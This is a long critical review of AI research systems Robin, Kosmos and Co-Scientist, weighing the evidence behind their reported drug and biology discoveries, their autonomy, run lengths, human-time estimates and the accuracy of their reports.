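Robin used its findings from the first round to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best result came from ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

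In the 2025 preprint, Finch's analysis put phagocytosis with ripasudil at 7.5 times the level in the DMSO controls, while a human analysis of the same experiment put it at 1.75 times. The human analyst had also removed background fluorescence, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that background as minimal, so it is unlikely to explain a fourfold disagreement. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, Robin's figure in the *Nature* version is 1.89 and the human figure is still 1.75. The trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. They did agree that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, but anyone relying on Finch's first estimate would have expected a much larger effect.

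The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also weak. The researchers took their doses from earlier papers and chose the highest when they found several, so they used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure. The later figures of 1.89 for ripasudil and nearly 2 for Y-27632 come from different experiments, but they give little reason to think the second round found a stronger drug.

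Robin did find a more practical drug, because ripasudil already has a safety record as an eye treatment. It is less clear whether Robin needed the laboratory results to find it. A useful control would have been to ask Robin for a second list of candidate drugs without giving it the data from the first round. If ripasudil had still ranked near the top, that would suggest the laboratory feedback contributed less to the finding.

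### What the *Nature* version added

The 2026 publication gave more prominence to KL001, an experimental compound that affects the body's daily (circadian) rhythm. Ghareeb and colleagues write in Edison Scientific's announcement that Robin proposed using KL001 to increase phagocytosis by changing the circadian rhythm of RPE cells, a mechanism that, to their knowledge, nobody had suggested before. The 2025 preprint had already listed KL001 among the drugs for the phagocytosis assay, at 50 micromolar, but did not discuss a result.

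KL001 may be a more original idea than ripasudil, but it would be harder to turn into a treatment. Nobody has used it in humans, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing an approved drug.

The developers also report validation in primary human RPE stem cells. Primary cells come directly from tissue, so they usually resemble cells in the body more closely than a long-established line such as ARPE-19. This makes the evidence more relevant to the human eye, although the announcement does not include effect sizes or the names of the drugs that worked in these cells.

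The published evidence for these drugs still comes only from cells in dishes, and a three-hour experiment cannot show how a drug will affect a disease that develops over years. Animal studies would have to show that a safe dose reaches the RPE and increases phagocytosis there for long enough to matter. Trials in patients would then have to show that the drug slows vision loss. Nature Asia reports that the developers call for preclinical tests and clinical trials.

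### The dispute over novelty

Ghareeb and colleagues described ripasudil as a new proposal for treating dry macular degeneration, but critics replied that earlier research had come close to suggesting it. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Laura Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis, and he thought the developers would readily admit this. Tran also cites a 2017 review by Yamaguchi and colleagues that discussed ROCK as a drug target for retinal diseases.

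Other parts of the idea were also public. Robin's literature search had found a paper reporting that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in human RPE cells that were poor at it. In 2021, Mao and Finnemann had reported that blocking ROCK could restore phagocytosis in RPE cells missing an important receptor. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened for drugs that boost this process in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform Reveals Inducers of Photoreceptor Outer Segments Phagocytosis* (2020), though their keywords suggest they were studying an inherited retinal disease rather than macular degeneration.

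The developers counter that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease. Earlier proposals were for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and for other retinal diseases. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, told Tran that the two forms diverge substantially as they progress and that patients with the dry form lack effective treatment. The team also said the hypothesis would have been very difficult to reach without its agents.

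They do not claim a great creative leap. They told Tran that ripasudil is not a "move 37", referring to the move that surprised expert players and helped the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because it meant people found the idea believable.

Both sides can be right, because the exact combination of drug and disease may be new even if the biological reasoning was already published. Such combinations can still be valuable. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action researchers understood well by 2010. It took another ten years for anyone to find that the drug could protect hearing, although this effect follows directly from that action.

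Robin's design also makes surprising suggestions unlikely, since its judge favours drugs with strong existing evidence. It doesn't reliably filter out familiar ideas either. Its list for glaucoma ranked ripasudil third, even though doctors already use that drug for the disease. A fair test of the developers' claim would be to give specialists the same brief and count how many suggest a ROCK inhibitor. Kording's remark suggests that quite a few might, but nobody can tell just by looking at Robin's answer afterwards.

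### How much of the project was automatic

The 2025 preprint's abstract calls Robin "capable of fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process", but the next sentence describes its approach as "semi-autonomous". The more modest term was therefore not added for *Nature*. But the developers' public claims did become more restrained. In 2025, Rodriques and colleagues called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", while their May 2026 update stresses that Robin combines hypothesis generation, experimental strategy and data analysis in one workflow.

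Robin is better described as "semi-autonomous" because people chose the doses, replaced the material for the cells to swallow and planned the analysis. These are intellectual steps, and each can change the result. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin does not produce precise laboratory protocols and that Finch depends heavily on instructions from experts. Stuff, a technology magazine, makes the same point about Finch in its commentary on the *Nature* paper. It adds that the literature agents beat general-purpose models in tests, while Finch did less well on questions about statistics and bioinformatics.

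Still, Robin's contribution went well beyond summarising papers. It proposed the mechanism, the assay and the drugs, and it suggested the follow-up experiment.

### Computing time and project time

According to AI Directory, a website that summarised the *Nature* papers, Robin reviewed 551 papers in about 30 minutes. The total matches the 151 papers on disease mechanisms plus roughly 400 on phagocytosis and treatments. FutureHouse, Robin's developer, gives a rough estimate that a person would need 540 hours, or about an hour per paper. The 30 minutes covers only the reading.

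The project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to the submission of the preprint, including the time spent building the software. It included at least three phagocytosis experiments, each with a seven-day wait for the cells to mature. If the researchers ran the experiments one after another, these waits took at least three weeks.

No agent had to keep working during those weeks. The written goal, the ranked drug list and the data files preserved the information needed for the next stage, including which drug was in which well. The researchers chose the objective, remembered why they were running each experiment, decided when to return to Robin and told it what kind of analysis they wanted. Robin then used the findings to propose the next drugs.

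This was manageable with one disease and two rounds of drugs, but a project with hundreds of hypotheses would need better records. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that AI systems maintain a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose the experiments. Zitnik describes the present loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal" and calls for systems that learn over time from slow and noisy experimental feedback. Robin's laboratory results changed the information its models received in the next round but did not change the models themselves.

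## How Kosmos sustains a twelve-hour run

Robin waits for researchers between rounds, but Kosmos works without them for up to twelve hours. It sets its own tasks, using a shared record of what its agents have found.

### One cycle of a run

According to Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos begins each cycle by querying the structured world model. It then proposes up to ten tasks and starts a separate agent for each, with the agents working in parallel. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to the world model and queries it again to plan the next cycle.

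Each task goes to one of two kinds of agent. A data analysis agent writes and runs code in a Jupyter notebook, much as Finch does in Robin. A literature agent searches for papers and reads them in full. An average run has nearly five analyses for every literature search.

The study of cooled mouse brains shows how one task leads to another. In an early analysis, Kosmos found that nucleotide metabolism had changed more than any other pathway. It later found that the raw materials for recycling nucleotides had fallen while the finished products had risen. A literature agent found papers describing recycling as a way for cells to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos then tested the rival explanation, that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch. It found no strong correlation between the products and the ingredients for new synthesis, so it settled on recycling.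 Mitchener and colleagues caution that the measurements came from a single point in time and could not rule out new synthesis.

The agent that ran the last test did not need the notebook from the first, because the world model indicated that nucleotides were worth investigating.

A failed task doesn't have to stop a run either. In a study of scarring in the heart, one statistical test failed partly because the data file stored many very small p-values as zero. Kosmos didn't fix the test and moved on to another method.

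### What the developers disclose about the world model

Mitchener and colleagues call the world model the core advance in Kosmos, but they describe it almost entirely by what it does. It stores summaries, provides information for planning, and links each finding to the notebook or paper it came from. These links let the final reports cite a source for every statement.

Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether the world model is a database, a network of linked claims or a set of text files. They also do not say how long the summaries are, how the software chooses which entries to use in planning, or what it does when a new result contradicts an old one. They do not name the language models inside Kosmos. The code they released covers the paper's data analysis and figures, so another group could build something similar but not reproduce Kosmos.

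The notes to *Automating Science*, a later Latent Space podcast interview with Andrew White, who designed the world model, describe the model as a distilled memory and compare it to a Git repository. Programmers use Git to keep a shared history of changes to their code. According to the notes, the team failed for weeks before Kosmos worked, and the breakthrough was adding data analysis to the loop, because literature search alone had not been enough. This is plausible, since analyzing the dataset can eliminate some of the almost endless hypotheses that papers can suggest.

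*How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) defines the world model differently, as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out. This is closer to the usual meaning in AI, where a world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. One record could both store findings and predict results, since a finding that cooled brains recycle nucleotides also predicts what a direct measurement of recycling would show. But the simpler description, a store of findings, is enough to explain how the 2025 version kept a run going.

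### How the world model gets round the context window

Each agent is a separate instance, so its code, error messages and papers take up space in its own context window. Once it finishes, the rest of the system can work from a summary.

In the November 2025 launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that Kosmos stays on its objective over tens of millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. As an illustration, suppose a run uses 20 million tokens, spread evenly over its 202 rollouts, or about 99,000 per rollout. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens could hold a whole rollout, but only 1% of the run. If each rollout left a summary of, say, 400 tokens (about 300 words), all the summaries together would come to about 81,000 tokens, few enough for Kosmos to read the run's entire history each time it planned a cycle.

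However, a summary can hide a mistake. In the mouse study, one agent apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals, which made a weak, non-significant correlation look very strong. A human evaluator discovered this by redoing the analysis. A planner reading only a summary would have had no sign of the error unless it happened to assign another agent to check the result.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the world model. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos runs for eight times as many iterations as earlier systems and writes 9.8 times as much code as Robin, but they did not test Kosmos without the world model or with a plain list of summaries in its place. Kosmos also differs from Robin in other ways, such as running a flexible mix of tasks, and these may account for some of the difference.

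### A long run made of short rollouts

A twelve-hour run of 20 cycles averages 36 minutes per cycle. That time has to cover planning, the slowest of the parallel agents and the summaries, so most rollouts probably take less than 36 minutes.

The work in each rollout is modest too. In an average run, Kosmos writes 42,000 lines of code in 166 analysis rollouts, or about 250 lines each, and reads 1,500 papers in 36 literature rollouts, or about 42 each. It can do this much because it can run ten agents at once. If all ten worked for the whole of each 36-minute cycle, they would complete six hours of agent work per cycle and 120 hours over the run.

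These figures are approximate. Twenty cycles of ten tasks would make 200 rollouts, and the average run has 202, so the average must be slightly more than 20 cycles. One of the published runs had 35 cycles. If it finished within twelve hours, its cycles took about 21 minutes each. If they took 36 minutes each, the run lasted 21 hours. Mitchener and colleagues do not give the duration of individual runs.

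The number of cycles also limits how far one line of reasoning can go. Ten agents running in parallel cannot build on each other's results until the next cycle, so a 20-cycle run can produce a chain of at most 20 dependent tasks, however many rollouts it contains. Doubling the number of parallel agents would broaden the search without lengthening this chain.

A twelve-hour run shows that software can divide a large investigation into pieces of half an hour or less and pass the results between them. It is only weak evidence that a single agent can stay coherent for twelve hours. The objective has to last for the whole run, but the software can keep it as text and supply it whenever it plans new tasks.

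### Two estimates of the equivalent human time

Mitchener and colleagues estimated how long a scientist would need to do the work of one run. Their first method counts the tasks and assigns a time to each:

| Work in an average run | Amount | Assumed time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyses | 166 | 2 hours | 332 hours |
| Papers read | 1,500 | 15 minutes | 375 hours |
| Both | | | 707 hours |

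At 174 working hours a month, 707 hours is 4.1 months. The standard deviation between runs was 0.85 months. Mitchener and colleagues report six runs in the text but seven in the figure caption.

This method measures how much Kosmos does in a run, and a person would probably do much less to reach the same findings. More than half of the estimated time is reading, but few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to interpret one dataset. At five minutes per paper instead of fifteen, the estimate would fall to 2.6 months.

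Most of the rollouts don't appear directly in the results either. A typical run ends with three or four accounts of discoveries, each drawing on eight or nine rollouts, so together they use at most 36 of the 202. Some of the others may have been useful for ruling out wrong explanations, but the estimate counts a dead end the same as a discovery.

The two-hour figure is also an assumption. In the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks say it matches estimates by METR, a research organisation, of the length of software tasks that AI agents could handle. Timing scientists on a sample of the actual analyses would be a better method. The result could be higher or lower, particularly since the estimate excludes time for planning the project or writing it up.

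The second estimate comes from seven collaborators who had supplied the research questions. They judged that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2.49. With so few answers, the average is imprecise. If the seven were a random sample of scientists, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.8 to 8.4 months, which includes the first estimate.

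The questionnaire makes the result difficult to interpret. Collaborators had to imagine that their laboratory had received the data on 1 January and estimate how much calendar time would pass before it produced similar findings. They separately estimated how many full-time employees would work on the project. Mitchener and colleagues do not say whether they combined the two answers. Six calendar months could mean three person-months of work if one person works half time, or twelve if two people work full time.

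The collaborators also had reasons to be generous in their estimates. The people credited with evaluating Kosmos's output are co-authors of the paper, and they knew that an AI system had produced the reports. The estimates also cover only the time needed to reach a finding, whether or not it is correct. Evaluators judged 79.4% of sampled statements from Kosmos's reports to be accurate.

The developers were sceptical of the six-month figure and wrote in the announcement that human estimates of time saved are "intrinsically suspect". They defend it partly by pointing to three findings that Kosmos reproduced, each of which had originally taken scientists about four months. This is better evidence than a hypothetical question because the scientists did the work, but the developers acknowledge that nobody recorded what share of those months they spent on it.

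Researchers also did some of the work behind at least one of these findings before Kosmos started. In the mouse study, they had to establish that the brain was protected only when the animals became cold, and decide that this was worth pursuing. Kosmos started with that fact, and its objective was to find which metabolic changes might explain it.

The two estimates make it plausible that a run contains a few months' worth of reading and analysis, but they don't show that a laboratory using Kosmos would finish a project months earlier. To estimate the time saved, the developers would have to subtract the time scientists spend preparing the data and checking the output. Each account of a discovery contains about 25 claims, so a run that produces four accounts leaves a scientist with about 100 claims to assess. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can assess them reliably.

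### What additional cycles add

The collaborators rated Kosmos's output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. The number of findings they considered valuable increased with the number of cycles, as did the estimated time a human would need to do the same work. The developers describe the increase as linear and call it one of the first scaling laws for scientific research that relates results to test-time compute.

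The trend is based on three data points and seven raters, so "scaling law" is a strong term for it. The estimated human time only roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, although Kosmos had done four times as many cycles. If 20 cycles were worth 6.14 months, the first five were worth about 3.1 months, or 0.6 per cycle, and the remaining fifteen added another 3.1 months, or 0.2 per cycle. A straight line through these two points would imply two months of work before the first cycle, so the gains must have been faster at the beginning.

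In the launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks say the team used "blinded evaluation" for the shallower runs, but they do not explain what the team concealed from the raters. If the raters did not know how many cycles had produced each report, they could not have favoured longer runs just because they expected more from them. It is also unclear whether the reports came from three stages of the same run, as the paper suggests, or from separate runs of different lengths, as the announcement implies. Separate runs would add random variation to the comparison, because Kosmos can take a different direction each time.

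At cycle 20, the collaborators rated the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel and the reasoning behind them as moderate to deep. The paper gives no such ratings for cycles 5 and 10, so the published results support the claim that longer runs produce more findings, but not that they produce deeper ones.

The test did not compare one run of 20 cycles with four separate runs of five cycles, which together would use about as much computation. By the collaborators' estimates, the four short runs would be worth up to 12 months of human work, twice as much as the long run, if their findings did not overlap. The findings probably would overlap, perhaps heavily, and a short run could not follow a long chain of dependent steps. But without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the benefit comes from a long shared memory and how much from doing more analyses.

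### Rabbit holes and the tau study

The developers write in their announcement that Kosmos often "goes down rabbit holes" or pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that this becomes more likely the longer it runs. They expect that the value of a run might eventually fall as it gets deeper, and that better language models will probably be needed to prevent this.

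Some of this follows from running so many analyses. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one test in 20 will be significant by chance when there is no real effect. If each of 166 analyses contained one such test, they would produce about eight false positives on average. Real notebooks may contain many tests, though Kosmos sometimes corrects for this. A shared record can make the problem worse, because a chance result from one cycle may become the starting point for several tasks in the next.

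Kosmos can also make a weak correlation sound convincing. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, re-examined a proposed link between DNA repair genes and cells' response to radiation. They found that 76% of randomly chosen gene sets correlated with the response at least as strongly as the repair genes did.

One published run may have gone on too long. Researchers asked Kosmos what sequence of events leads to the build-up of tau, a protein that forms tangles inside neurons in Alzheimer's disease. They gave it protein measurements from neurons with and without tau deposits. Mitchener and colleagues let Kosmos run for 35 iterations and generated reports after iterations 8 and 35. They found that the discoveries from iteration 8 made a more cohesive narrative than those from iteration 35.

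They then wrote new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, and generated the final version from these and the rollouts from all 35 iterations. People therefore chose the story, but the software could still draw on evidence from the 27 later iterations. Mitchener and colleagues do not say how much those iterations contributed.

This is only one run, and a cohesive report is not necessarily more accurate than a disjointed one. The later research may have been good and the writing stage weak, since 35 iterations of results are harder to combine into a clear account than eight. Still, the case shows that the automatic report at the end of a run is not always the best one, and that scientists may benefit from seeing intermediate reports. It also makes the tau study a poor example of Kosmos working alone from start to finish.

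### Different wording and repeated runs

The way scientists prepare the data can change Kosmos's direction, as can the wording of the objective. For three of the published discoveries, preliminary runs on differently processed input data had a different focus and different results. Mitchener and colleagues report this but do not show those results, so readers cannot judge how large the differences were.

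Two runs with the same objective and data may lead to different discoveries, because a small difference in the first cycle can affect every later cycle through the world model. If one run happens to record a striking result about fats and another records one about nucleotides, their later tasks may be quite different.

The developers often run Kosmos several times on one objective to sample the directions it might take. This is sensible for exploration, but it makes it harder to judge what a single run can do. That judgment depends on how many runs preceded each published discovery and how the researchers chose between them. At the launch price of $200 a run, which the developers described as heavily discounted, five runs would cost $1,000 and leave the scientist with five sets of reports to check.

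The published inputs confirm that at least one study, on solar cells, had earlier attempts. Its instructions warned that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a measure of electrical performance, and told it to use the values in the researchers' summary table if its own results differed. The new run included this correction because a person had noticed the mistake and added the warning to the prompt.

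Repeated runs could also serve as a check. If five independent runs from slightly reworded prompts all arrived at the same mechanism, that would be some evidence that the finding did not depend on the path one run happened to take. As with Robin's combined rollouts, the runs could still all share a mistake. The developers ran a smaller check of this kind on the tau finding, and five new rollouts of the data analysis agent all supported it. But they told the agent exactly which claim to test, so this tested the calculation and not whether Kosmos would find the same thing again.

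### Later versions of Kosmos

By May 2026, Edison Scientific had redesigned Kosmos. White and colleagues say the previous version, which they call "Legacy Kosmos", took one prompt and "worked for days". This is hard to reconcile with the twelve-hour limit in the 2025 paper, but they may be describing later runs or speaking loosely.

Longer runs are not always better. Someone asked the old version of Kosmos whether it was safe to take two tablets of Claritin, a common allergy medicine, in one day. A pharmacist could answer that in a minute, but Kosmos followed its fixed way of investigating and built a complex model of how the body processes the drug, using patents and clinical trial results.

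Legacy Kosmos sent each task to a specialised agent with tools hand-built by the developers. The new version puts the world model inside a persistent agent that works mainly by writing whatever code it needs. This agent can also call on subagents, for example to run ten literature searches at once. The subagents work on separate virtual computers but share a file system, so they can pass on whole files as well as summaries.

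Scientists can also talk to Kosmos while it works. They can discuss the approach, give feedback, ask for a web page showing its progress, or tell it to start a new project. This removes one of the main limitations of the 2025 version. It should also reduce the time spent on unpromising lines of work, because a scientist can interrupt one before it takes up the rest of the run.

It also makes the length of a run harder to define. Kosmos can send an email about relevant new papers a day after answering a question, and White and colleagues write that it will "idly explore the papers and ideas it has". They do not say how long this lasts or what limits the developers put on it.

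*Announcing Edison Advances* (White, Skarlinski and Hinks, 2026) lists long-horizon tasks among the abilities Edison wants to improve. It reports that Kosmos, directed by research staff, helped develop a model that reads diagrams of molecules in patents, but not how long this took or how often the staff intervened. Neither this announcement nor the account of the redesign repeats the comparison of 5, 10 and 20 cycles, so the published evidence on what longer runs add still comes from the older version of Kosmos.

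The company's plans for drug development extend beyond individual runs. In *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, Rodriques (2026) argues that the full benefit will come only when AI systems learn continuously from a whole organisation's work. In May 2026, the drug company Incyte and Edison Scientific announced that Incyte would use Kosmos throughout its research and development, with "continuous learning" from its laboratory and clinical data. That could mean adding new results to a record that Kosmos consults, or retraining the models on them.

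## Whether the reported discoveries hold up

The developers of Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos have reported discoveries on subjects from leukaemia to solar cells, and the evidence for them varies a lot. The weakest evidence is agreement with a result scientists already have, especially if the system and the scientists analysed the same data. A finding is more credible if the same pattern appears in data the system never saw, and still more credible if a laboratory experiment confirms it. Replication by an unconnected group protects against mistakes that the developers and their collaborators might share, and a drug must finally be tested in patients to see whether it helps them.

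| Discovery | System | Best published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia | Co-Scientist | Experiments on cell lines |
| Drugs against liver scarring | Co-Scientist | Experiments on human liver organoids |
| How certain genetic elements spread between bacteria | Co-Scientist | Agreement with experiments that scientists had already done |
| Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | Robin | Experiments on cells |
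| Nucleotide recycling in cooled brains | Kosmos | Agreement with scientists' analysis of the same data |
| How a genetic variant protects against diabetes | Kosmos | Partial support in other genetic data |
| Loss of flippases in ageing neurons | Kosmos | Similar patterns in other mouse data and in human data |

None of the papers on the three systems reports a benefit to patients.

### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

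Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. Gottweis and colleagues gave cancer specialists a list of 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked drug candidates for AML. The specialists chose five to test, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse and resistance.

Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells, but the other two drugs, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, did not. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was the most potent. Its IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four AML cell lines and much higher in TK6, a non-leukaemic line. Cerivastatin is a less practical lead because its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage.

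Binimetinib was also not a new idea for AML. An earlier phase II trial had tested it in heavily pretreated patients with RAS mutations and found limited efficacy. Gottweis and colleagues write that Co-Scientist proposed a different use, as a first treatment for patients who have not had chemotherapy. But when they later asked Co-Scientist to consider clinical factors such as drug interactions, it recommended binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients, a group close to the one in the earlier trial.

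For a second test, the researchers asked for drugs with no previous preclinical evidence against AML. They gave Co-Scientist no expert feedback and no scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells depend on. Specialists again made the final selection, choosing three candidates from the list. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect, but KIRA6, which blocks a stress-response protein called IRE1α, inhibited several cell lines:

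| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with TK6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times more sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 times more sensitive |
| TK6 (not AML) | 180 nM | |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | 4.8 times less sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | 9.7 times less sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and TK6 as a possible therapeutic window, meaning a range of doses that harms the cancer more than healthy tissue. But the non-leukaemic cells were more sensitive to KIRA6 than two of the four AML lines were. KIRA6 might therefore help against one subtype of AML, as the researchers suggest, but these results do not support using it against AML in general. Like KL001 in the Robin project, it is a research compound with no record of safe use in patients.

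The researchers also tested seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly reinforced each other. In KG-1a cells, which have a mutation in the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53* and resist chemotherapy, some combinations worked better than expected and others worse.

Across the two single-drug tests, four of eight candidates were active. With so few drugs, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying hit rate runs from about 16% to 84%. The experiments also had no comparison group of drugs that specialists had chosen without Co-Scientist, or of drugs picked at random. This matters because many compounds can kill leukaemia cells in a dish. The hit rate measures the combined judgment of Co-Scientist and the specialists, so nobody can tell from it how much Co-Scientist contributed.

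Gottweis and colleagues call the experiments a viability check. They list reasons why a drug that works on cell lines may fail in people, including poor absorption and the protective environment of the bone marrow.

### Liver disease

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue gradually replaces healthy liver. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic targets, proteins that change gene activity without changing the DNA itself. Experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist identified drugs for each target. The researchers tested the drugs on hepatic organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that reproduce some features of the organ.

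Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use against a type of cancer. Organoids are a more realistic model than a single cell line, so this result is somewhat stronger than the leukaemia results. But it has the same gaps, since experts chose the hypotheses and there were only three.

Google DeepMind also reports that Filippo Menolascina of the University of Edinburgh used Co-Scientist to investigate why resmetirom, a drug for a common inflammatory liver disease, helps only some eligible patients. Co-Scientist's hypothesis was that a group of proteins called the NLRP3 inflammasome links the inflammation to changes in metabolism. Google DeepMind writes that the hypothesis was "later experimentally verified" but gives no data or description of the experiment, so for now the claim is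 weak evidence that the hypothesis is correct.

The evidence is thin partly because such experiments are slow. Zitnik contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where software can check a candidate solution with little effort, often as soon as a model produces it. In those fields, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A biology laboratory may have to choose three of thirty hypotheses to test, and even well-run tests of those three give only partial information.

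### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid, the protein shell that holds its DNA. To enter a new cell, it also needs a tail, which it takes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Phage tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs appeared in many species.

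Researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could exist across bacterial species, a question they had already answered but not published. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to widen their range of hosts, which matched the researchers' main finding.

This is agreement with a known result, but an unusually good example of it. The group could compare the hypothesis with real experiments, and Co-Scientist could not have copied the answer from their unpublished manuscript. The correct hypothesis was also first on the list, so nobody had to pick it out of dozens of suggestions.

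Critics object that earlier papers by the same group contained much of the answer. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the group had published a paper two years earlier on how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and that Co-Scientist had been given this paper. At that time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Their later, unpublished discovery was that it could also use tails from outside the cell.

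José Penadés, one of the researchers, told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that Co-Scientist had put them together. He thus concedes much of the objection but defends the result. Many discoveries come from joining published pieces, and the group had not found this connection immediately despite knowing the pieces better than anyone. Co-Scientist may have had an advantage because it was not constrained by their assumption about where the tails came from.

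The researchers' question also helped Co-Scientist, because they had already identified a puzzle that had an answer and directed the system to the right kind of genetic element. Finding that puzzle among all the unexplained facts in microbiology would have been a different and probably harder task. One success also can't show how often Co-Scientist would solve such problems. Testing it on many questions with unpublished answers, and counting the failures, would give a better estimate.

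### How accurate Kosmos's reports are

Mitchener and colleagues, who developed Kosmos, counted failures among individual statements. They took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts could not see the code or papers behind a statement, and had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

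| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts are whole numbers inferred from the percentages in the paper, and they add up to 102. If these counts are right, interpretations made up 19% of the statements but 38% of the errors. The sample of interpretations is small, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

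At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the 25 claims in a typical account of a discovery would be wrong. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were correct would be 0.794²⁵, or about 0.3%. But errors probably cluster, because one bad calculation can affect several later claims. That would leave more accounts free of errors, with more errors in each of the rest.

A wrong gene count in a background paragraph may be harmless, but an error in the main conclusion matters much more. That conclusion is usually an interpretation of several analyses and papers, so the 57.9% figure is a better guide than the 79.4% to whether it is correct. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. The evaluators also noticed that Kosmos overstates its claims.

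The audit could be too generous because when an evaluator answered "unsure" about a malformed or incomplete statement, the developers clarified it or supplied more information and asked again. An ordinary user would have only the original statement. The audit also did not assess whether Kosmos had chosen worthwhile analyses, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, so a report could score well if it contained many true but unimportant statements.

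### Reproduced results

Three of the seven discoveries in the Kosmos paper reproduce earlier findings. In the study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos and the original researchers both concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides. For the 15 metabolites that Kosmos ranked highest, the two estimates of the change were almost identical (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

The R² is less impressive than it looks because both analyses used the same measurements from the same mice, so their results should be almost the same. It shows that Kosmos handled the data correctly, but it does not confirm any claim about the brain.

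It is more impressive that Kosmos picked out nucleotide recycling from everything else in the data while the original study was still unpublished. Nine of its top 15 metabolites were also in the researchers' top 15. But the researchers had suggested only that recycling "could support energy conservation", so Kosmos matched their best guess about the mechanism, which neither had tested.

The other two reproduced results have similar limits. In the solar cell study, Kosmos reproduced the researchers' finding that humidity during heating was the most important factor for performance. It also found that electrical current fell as the amount of solvent vapour rose. The researchers had not reported this, but they then confirmed it in their own analysis.

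In the third study, Kosmos looked for mathematical patterns shared by the nervous systems of five species. It found the main patterns from an earlier preprint, which might have been in its models' training data. The developers controlled for this well by repeating the run with models trained before the preprint came out, and these also found the patterns. The numerical agreement was weaker than the developers' phrase "high concordance" suggests. For the number of partners per neuron, the correlation between Kosmos's estimates and the published ones was only 0.46, after the researchers had left out impossible values from two of the eight datasets.

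The study of scarring in the heart is one of four that the developers count as new contributions. Kosmos and human analysts used the same genetic data to look for proteins that might cause or prevent scarring. Each found 32 proteins, 31 of them the same, and both ranked SOD2 first. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects SOD2 by disrupting a binding site for a small regulatory RNA, but current databases list no predicted site there. SOD2 remains a reasonable lead, but the explanation for how the variant works may well be wrong.

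### The diabetes variant

Kosmos's diabetes study depends on a much weaker chain of evidence. The researchers gave it data on 7,925 genetic variants and asked how some of them might protect people against type 2 diabetes. Kosmos invented a score to rank the variants:

score = PIP × (1 + concordance + experimental evidence)

PIP is the estimated probability that a variant causes the statistical association in its region. The concordance term counts how many of three types of data, such as gene activity, point in the expected direction. The evidence term adds one point if the variant is predicted to disrupt a site where a regulatory protein binds, and another if ChIP-seq, a laboratory method for locating such proteins on DNA, supports the prediction. The variant rs9379084 scored 6, the maximum.

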